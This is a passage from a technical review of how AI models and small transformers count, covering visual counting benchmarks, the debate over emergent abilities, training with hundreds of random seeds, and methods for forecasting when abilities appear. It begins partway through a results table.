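| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 89% | 52% |

The numbers at which these models' accuracy breaks range from 3 to 150. If the models all shared a limit like the human one, the breaks should come at similar numbers. Some of the values are uncertain because there were few images per number. For example, the 95% interval for Grok 4.20 runs from 3 to 20.

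The wide ranges also may not reflect judgments at a glance. Although Jia and colleagues asked only for a number, several models reasoned in hidden text first. Gemini 3.7 Flash typically used 480 hidden tokens per answer but 3,146 for 150 dots, much as people take longer to count larger sets. When the researchers switched reasoning off, GPT-5 mini's range shrank from 7 to 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 7 to 4. Tests of subitizing in models should therefore switch reasoning off or record how the number of hidden tokens changes around four.

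The tags helped few models. They raised Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on photographs of 2 to 10 objects from 66% to 79%, and Flash-Lite's on dots from 36% to 50%. But on the same dots, GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 48% to 18% and Grok 4.5's from 54% to 28%. No model gained reliably on crowded photographs. Listing coordinates without seeing any tags worked at least as well as tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons.

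A likely reason is that many models point to objects inaccurately. Gemini 3.7 Flash's tags were typically off by 0.16% of the image's shorter side. GPT-5 mini's were typically off by 4%, and it left 79% of the objects untagged. A lack of one-by-one attention cannot be the only obstacle for such a model, because it also fails to locate the objects. However, the survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that leading models often match specialised counting programs when told to locate the objects before counting them.

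For models that point precisely, the tags affect the answer. After the first round of tagging, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged that object again in 84% of cases, while GPT-5 mini did so in 33%. This experiment intervenes on the counting process, although it changes the picture rather than the network's activity.

The order of tagging should not affect the total, but it did for Flash-Lite. Its two totals for the same dots agreed 65% of the time when it tagged them in the same order twice, and 44% of the time when it tagged them in opposite orders. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the figures were 87% and 86%.

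A model that reasons in writing can also go back to estimating. With more than about 80 dots, answering step by step made Gemini 3.7 Flash less accurate than answering directly. In 6 of 30 step-by-step replies, it tallied the dots row by row and was right every time. In the other 24, it divided the picture into regions, estimated the number of dots in each and added the estimates, which gave the exact number only 8 times.

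### How well current models count in images

Current models count small groups in ordinary photographs fairly well. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,480 questions. The simplest questions used photographs with up to 20 objects of one kind, and the largest Qwen3.5 model answered 93% of them correctly. Most open models were right less than 10% of the time on images crowded with computer-drawn symbols. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, giving the exact number 49% of the time and coming within 5% of it 79% of the time. But when asked about objects that were not in the picture, it correctly answered zero only 55% of the time.

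Reasoning raised the accuracy of the Qwen3.5 models by 11 to 15 points, but it did not help language models count long rows of identical letters. This difference may exist because objects in a photograph are easier to tell apart. Some of the gain may also come from arithmetic, because Deng and colleagues included questions such as how many more apples than oranges there are.

Errors on photographs are sometimes very large. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports average errors of 4.4 objects for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4. Gemini's root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 23.7. The image generator Nano Banana 2 painted a mark on each object for a program to count. Its average error was higher than Gemini's, at 7.3, but its root mean squared error was lower, at 15.5. Marking the objects may prevent some of the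 worst misses.

Some of the newest models still fall far behind people when a scene contains mirrors or glass. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) asked 40 models about 546 such photographs. If a cat sits in front of a mirror, the picture shows two cats but the room contains one. For each scene, they asked how many objects are visible, how many there really are, how many are reflections, and how many appear both directly and as a reflection. People answered every question correctly for 96% of scenes. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model, did so for 13%, and GPT-6 Astra for 3%.

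Even when the models only had to count everything visible, without matching reflections to objects, Gemini was off by an average of 20% of the true number and GPT-6 Astra by 25%, compared with 0.6% for people. When the models had to work out how many objects there really were, their errors rose to 27% and 38%.

Higher image resolution helped only up to a point. When Lu and colleagues raised it from 1,024 to 4,096 pixels, the share of scenes for which Qwen3.8-27B got every answer right stayed at 7%. Asking all the questions about a scene together raised that share to 24%. The picture was the same, so at least some of the errors came from how the model used the information in the picture. The extra questions may also have helped by revealing that some of the objects were reflections.

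## Counting models trained from hundreds of seeds, and what can be forecast

Most counting experiments use a single trained copy of each model. But training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so a second copy of the same design can turn out differently. If one copy learns to count and another doesn't, a difference between one small model and one large one may reflect chance as well as size. This matters for the dispute over emergent abilities, which began with graphs that mostly showed one model at each size.

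### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected examples of emergent abilities, tasks on which models scored no better than guessing until they reached a certain size. GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until it had 13 billion parameters. On a test of word meanings, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design was at fault. PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later succeeded.

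Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) offered a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that nonlinear or discontinuous scores create the jumps. Suppose a model has to write 60 numbers in a row and gets each one right with probability p. The whole sequence is right with probability

p⁶⁰,

if the errors are independent. When p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the share of perfect sequences rises from 5% to 55%. The model has improved slightly at each step, but a test that counts only perfect sequences shows a leap.

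Wei and colleagues had noted this possibility themselves. On six tasks, larger models gave the right answer a higher probability even while their accuracy stayed flat. But they also found jumps in multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to get a long sequence right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

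### Training the same network 250 times

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides overlooked the role of chance. They trained small transformers on a counting task and an addition task, with 250 random seeds for each size of counting network. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples.

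The counting task is closer to reciting numbers than to counting objects. The network is given two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training sequences had up to 30 numbers, and test sequences had 60. A network that has learned a general rule (add one, and stop at the second number) should work at both lengths. Zhao and colleagues trained about 3,000 networks, covering eight widths at a depth of four layers and five depths at a fixed width.

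At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that wrote most of the long sequences correctly and one that wrote few or none. An example with made-up numbers shows what this does to a graph of accuracy against size. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones 5%, whatever their size, and that larger networks succeed more often. If q is the share that succeeds, the average score is

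90q + 5(1 − q).

| Network size | Share that succeeds | Average score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Large | 50% | 47.5% | 5% or 90% |
| Very large | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |

The average score rises by 17 points at each step, while the typical network's score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trained one network of each size would see a single clean jump 54% of the time. The jump would reflect a real difference between the networks, but it would appear at a size that depends on chance, since no size in this example is special. In 36% of cases the curve would go up and down, and in the remaining 10% all four networks would score the same.

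To find the most and least abrupt curves, Zhao and colleagues used two measures:

linearity = I / root mean square of the steps,

breakthroughness = I / root median square of the steps,

where the steps are the changes in score from one size to the next and I is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. A single huge step raises the mean of the squares but hardly affects their median. The scores 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 give 4 on both measures, while 5, 6, 4, 90, 91 give a linearity of about 2 and a breakthroughness of about 55.

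On the counting task, seed 93 produced the sharpest jump and seed 205 the straightest line. Zhao and colleagues point out that the same seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so each curve is a series of separate draws. Among 250 such series, some will look like a jump and others like a steady rise, so the difference doesn't show that some seeds are inherently more likely to produce jumps.

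It takes many runs to see such a pattern. If each network had a 10% chance of success, all of a group of ten would fail about a third of the time. It takes about 90 networks of each size to reliably tell a 30% chance from a 50% one. Chang and Bisk reported the best of five runs for each of their counting networks, so they could show that a design can learn a task but not how often it does.

### Minimum size and a dip in the average

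Some networks seem too small to succeed. Every one-layer network, however wide, wrote sequences of 30 almost perfectly but failed at 60. With two layers, about three quarters succeeded. Zhao and colleagues infer that the general solution needs a minimum capacity. Once networks exceed it, a separate group of successful networks appears at once, rather than the whole population improving slowly. Most networks may succeed only at a larger size than this minimum, so someone who trained one network at each size could overestimate the minimum size.

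The experiment can't prove that one layer is too few, because even if none of 250 networks succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 1.2%. The failures at every width make it more plausible that one layer is too few, but training may also fail to find a solution that exists, as in the small networks that Behrens and colleagues trained on long lists.

In four-layer networks, the average score first fell with width and then rose again. Successful networks, meaning those that scored above 50%, kept improving as width increased, but over part of the range a smaller share of networks succeeded. For example, if the average score of successful networks rises from 80% to 88% while their share falls from 80% to 50%, and failed networks score 5%, the overall average drops from 65% to 46.5%. Zhao and colleagues do not explain why success became rarer. Their result is a reason for caution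 about single comparisons, such as the one in which Claude Opus 5 could count far fewer letters than Opus 4.6.

### Whether the score creates the two groups

A network gets credit for a sequence only if every number is right, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection could apply here too. Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a continuous score. For each test sequence x, they took the largest loss, which falls on the right token with the lowest probability, and then averaged over the set of test sequences X:

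error = (1/|X|) × Σ max_i loss(x_i).

They used the worst token because errors are rare, and an average over the whole sequence would hide a single wrong number.

The networks still formed two groups for addition, but for counting the failed networks were more spread out. Among the two-layer networks, where the split was clearest, the failed ones formed a wide, low peak. Zhao and colleagues also plotted the lowest probability given to any correct token, and on this measure the networks formed two groups in both tasks.

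The plots of probability are weaker evidence for two distinct kinds of network than they appear to be. They can have two peaks even if the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), vary between networks along a single bell curve. For a curve centred on zero, this happens when the standard deviation exceeds √2, because all log-odds above 3 become probabilities between 0.95 and 1, and all those below −3 become probabilities between 0 and 0.05. The loss has no upper limit, so it separates bad failures from mild ones. The case for two kinds of network is therefore stronger for addition than for counting, where networks seem to fail to different degrees.

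### Luck in larger models

Training hundreds of large models would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of an existing model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and replaced the last attention layer and the output weights in each with different random values. They then trained each copy on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of dozens of school and professional subjects. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to 0% and another scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The losses also formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). With the same mixture, every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 25% or more.

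A score of 0% on a test with four options means the copy never gave a valid answer. Most of the model still had its original weights, so the split mainly reflects whether a copy relearned how to answer. Failing to do so resembles a readout failure. Copies can therefore split into two groups even when the model already has much of what the task requires.

Other evidence suggests that the role of luck varies. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines ten training runs for each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. It reports that some abilities appear suddenly, at a random point in training, when the model learns the attention patterns the task requires. But Barez and colleagues cite a study in which abilities generally appeared at similar stages across runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

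The results of fine-tuning can also depend on luck. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three runs of the same recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model scored about 76, 76 and 68.7, a larger spread than any change to the recipe produced. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports success rates near 0.09 in 40% of runs and near 0.80 in the rest. With only ten runs, the evidence that these are two separate groups is only suggestive (p = 0.07). In that study, the choice of training data affected the results more than the seed did.

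### Whether a probe would have forecast counting

If chance decides which networks learn to count, a measurement inside the network might show the outcome before its answers do. The obvious measurement to try is a probe that reads the count. Ait Hou and colleagues measured probe accuracy and counting accuracy in seven models on the same 520 lists of common words.

| Model | Probe accuracy | Rank | Counting accuracy | Rank |
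|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.9% | 1 | 46.5% | 4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 96.2% | 2 | 30.2% | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.8% | 3 | 88.7% | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93.5% | 4 | 40.2% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.7% | 5 | 57.5% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 92.3% | 6 | 70.4% | 2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 91.9% | 7 | 39.2% | 6 |

The rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, the squares of d add up to 60, and

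ρ = 1 − 6 × 60 / (7 × (7² − 1)) ≈ −0.07.

So a better probe reading did not go with better counting. OLMo has the second-best reading and the worst counting accuracy.

Seven models are too few to rule out a real relationship, since a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The probe readings are also close together, and with 520 lists each is uncertain by about one percentage point either way, so the order of the bottom three means little. The probes may also have measured the length of the list instead of the intended quantity.

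The three ordinary Qwen2.5 models make a fairer comparison, because they come from one family and differ mainly in size. From 14 to 72 billion parameters, counting accuracy rose by 31 points, while the probe reading rose by 3. The reading was already nearly perfect in the smallest of the three, so a researcher with only that model could not have used it to tell how much larger a model had to be to count well. The Pythia models that predict line breaks showed a similar mismatch.

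The probe barely predicts which lists a model gets wrong. If correct probe readings and wrong model answers were unrelated, they would occur together on 27% of lists in Qwen2.5 32B (0.923 × 0.296), but they actually did so on 25%. In every model, the observed figure was within about two percentage points of the one expected by chance.

### Forecasts from fine-tuning

Another approach is to train small models briefly on the task and see how they respond. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, wanted to predict when models would rise above guessing, using only models that had not yet done so. They measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss L, the average loss when it predicts ordinary text, and described the jump as

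score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises in a straight line with slope A.

Fine-tuning on a task made the ability appear at a higher loss, and thus in weaker models. More fine-tuning examples shifted the point further. Snell and colleagues fitted this shift with

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. They then followed the curve down to the handful of examples that a prompt contains, which gives a forecast for the model without fine-tuning.

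The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the forecast came within 0.1 nats of the true point (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). The table shows how much more compute the first model with the ability used than the best model in the forecast.

| Task | Compute ahead |
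|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large difference in model size. For APPS, a hard programming test, Snell and colleagues forecast that LLaMA 2 models would start to beat guessing at a loss 0.15 nats lower than that of the largest model in the family. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion parameters, up from 70 billion. At that rate, 0.1 nats corresponds to nearly three times as many parameters. Nobody can check the forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists.

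The larger models in the other tests already existed, and the researchers compared several formulas on the same four tasks, so these were not forecasts of an unknown result. They also had only one training run for each model size, so if luck affects when an ability appears, the true point of emergence was partly luck. They did address the objection about scores by measuring the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and the jump remained.

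Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that the model already has or speeds up a change that further training would have caused. Garcia trained the attention weights of Qwen3-8B to count, but this didn't settle the question either. Forecasting doesn't require an answer as long as the shift is regular, but the shift may not be regular in models with a different design or training method.

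*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that measures, without fine-tuning, chances of success too small to show up in ordinary tests. For example, when Qwen2.5 32B miscounted a list of 11 words, it still gave the right second digit some probability, which such a method might detect. If that probability rises steadily with model size, one could forecast when the right digit will overtake the wrong one.

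### Forecasts from circuits during training

A third approach follows the parts of a circuit as they form. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports training a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network soon memorised its training problems but failed on new ones for thousands of passes through the data, then improved sharply. Researchers call this pattern grokking.

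Nanda and colleagues worked out the final circuit. It places each number on circles, much as language models do with digits, and adds by rotating. For an answer c to the problem a + b, the output combines waves of the form

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which are highest when c is right. Only five frequencies w mattered, so the researchers could follow the circuit with two measures. The restricted loss keeps only the waves at these frequencies and removes the rest of the output. The excluded loss removes those waves and tests what remains on the training problems, which shows how much the network still relies on memory.

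For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its training examples. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming. The network's answers to new problems improved only in the next phase, as training removed the memorised solution. For part of the time that the network failed on new problems, its failure resembled a readout failure, because a useful circuit existed but other parts of the network favoured different answers.

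Nanda and colleagues chose the five frequencies by studying the finished network, so this was not a forecast, and they say they cannot predict when the jump will come. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all evidence for early warnings also comes from researchers identifying a signal after training and then looking for it in earlier checkpoints.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested predictions on networks that had not yet been trained. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after seeing "A B" and later another "A". Induction relies on an attention head that looks at the previous token, and this head forms first. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed. They learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps, typically 975 steps after the head passed a fixed threshold. The networks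 learned induction in almost the same order as their heads formed (ρ = 0.98).

The training loss ranked the networks equally well, but it gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Howe then fixed the rule in advance, with a window of 300 steps for each forecast. The forecasts were right for all 10 networks of a new width and for 9 of 10 networks trained on a new artificial language.

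The fixed-gap rule failed in two further tests. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the appearance of the head and that of the ability. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction appears at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This worked for all five networks in a new test, but its forecasts are much less precise. For a warning at step 5,500, the window is 1,375 steps wide, which is most of the range between the earliest and latest of the original 30 networks.

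In the other test, the language made attention to the previous token useful even without induction. The previous-token head then formed in all 10 networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring an early improvement in behaviour as well as the head removed these false alarms. Across all the experiments, the suitable signal gave no false alarms in 33 networks that could not learn the ability, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

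Howe's experiments are the best evidence that a circuit can be used to predict when an ability will emerge, but they cover one simple ability whose components were already known. For most abilities, researchers don't know which component to watch. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) identifies a more basic gap: there is no theory yet for predicting which tasks a model will master just by getting larger and which require a different internal structure.

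### What each kind of failure would predict

If a model lacks a counting circuit, training has to build one, so a few fine-tuning examples should help little. Near the minimum model size for counting, some repeated training runs should succeed and others fail. An early warning that counting will emerge would have to come from a component the circuit needs. For counting characters, a natural candidate is the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to attend to the previous line break. But such heads may also form for other reasons, as the previous-token head did in Howe's altered language.

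An imprecise count should improve gradually, and the spread of a model's answers would be a better guide to its progress than how many answers are exactly right. The last column gives the chance that a model counts ten items correctly five times in a row, if its estimates have scalar variability with a Weber fraction w.

| w | One count right | Five counts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 26% | 0.1% |
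| 0.10 | 38% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 15% |
| 0.025 | 95% | 79% |

A test that requires all five would show a jump between the last two rows, although the model's precision only doubles there, just as it does between 0.10 and 0.05. Someone who measured w in several smaller models could predict this jump.

With a readout failure, a probe can read the count long before the model answers correctly. The probe therefore shows that the ability is within reach, but not when it will appear. A small change in training or in the prompt could be enough to produce correct answers at almost any model size, much as the chat format was for Qwen3-8B when it counted animals. Fine-tuning should forecast emergence better than model size does in these cases, because training on a few examples should shift the point of emergence a long way.

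Repeated training runs alone can't show whether a failed network lacks a counting circuit or has one but fails to read out its result, because either problem could divide the runs into two groups. Probing and patching the failed networks from Zhao and colleagues' experiment could help to distinguish the two. If these tests found a general rule inside a network that stops working after 30 numbers, luck would have affected the readout, whereas if they found none, it would have affected whether the circuit formed. Running the same tests on checkpoints saved during training would show whether either failure can be recognised before the final score is known.
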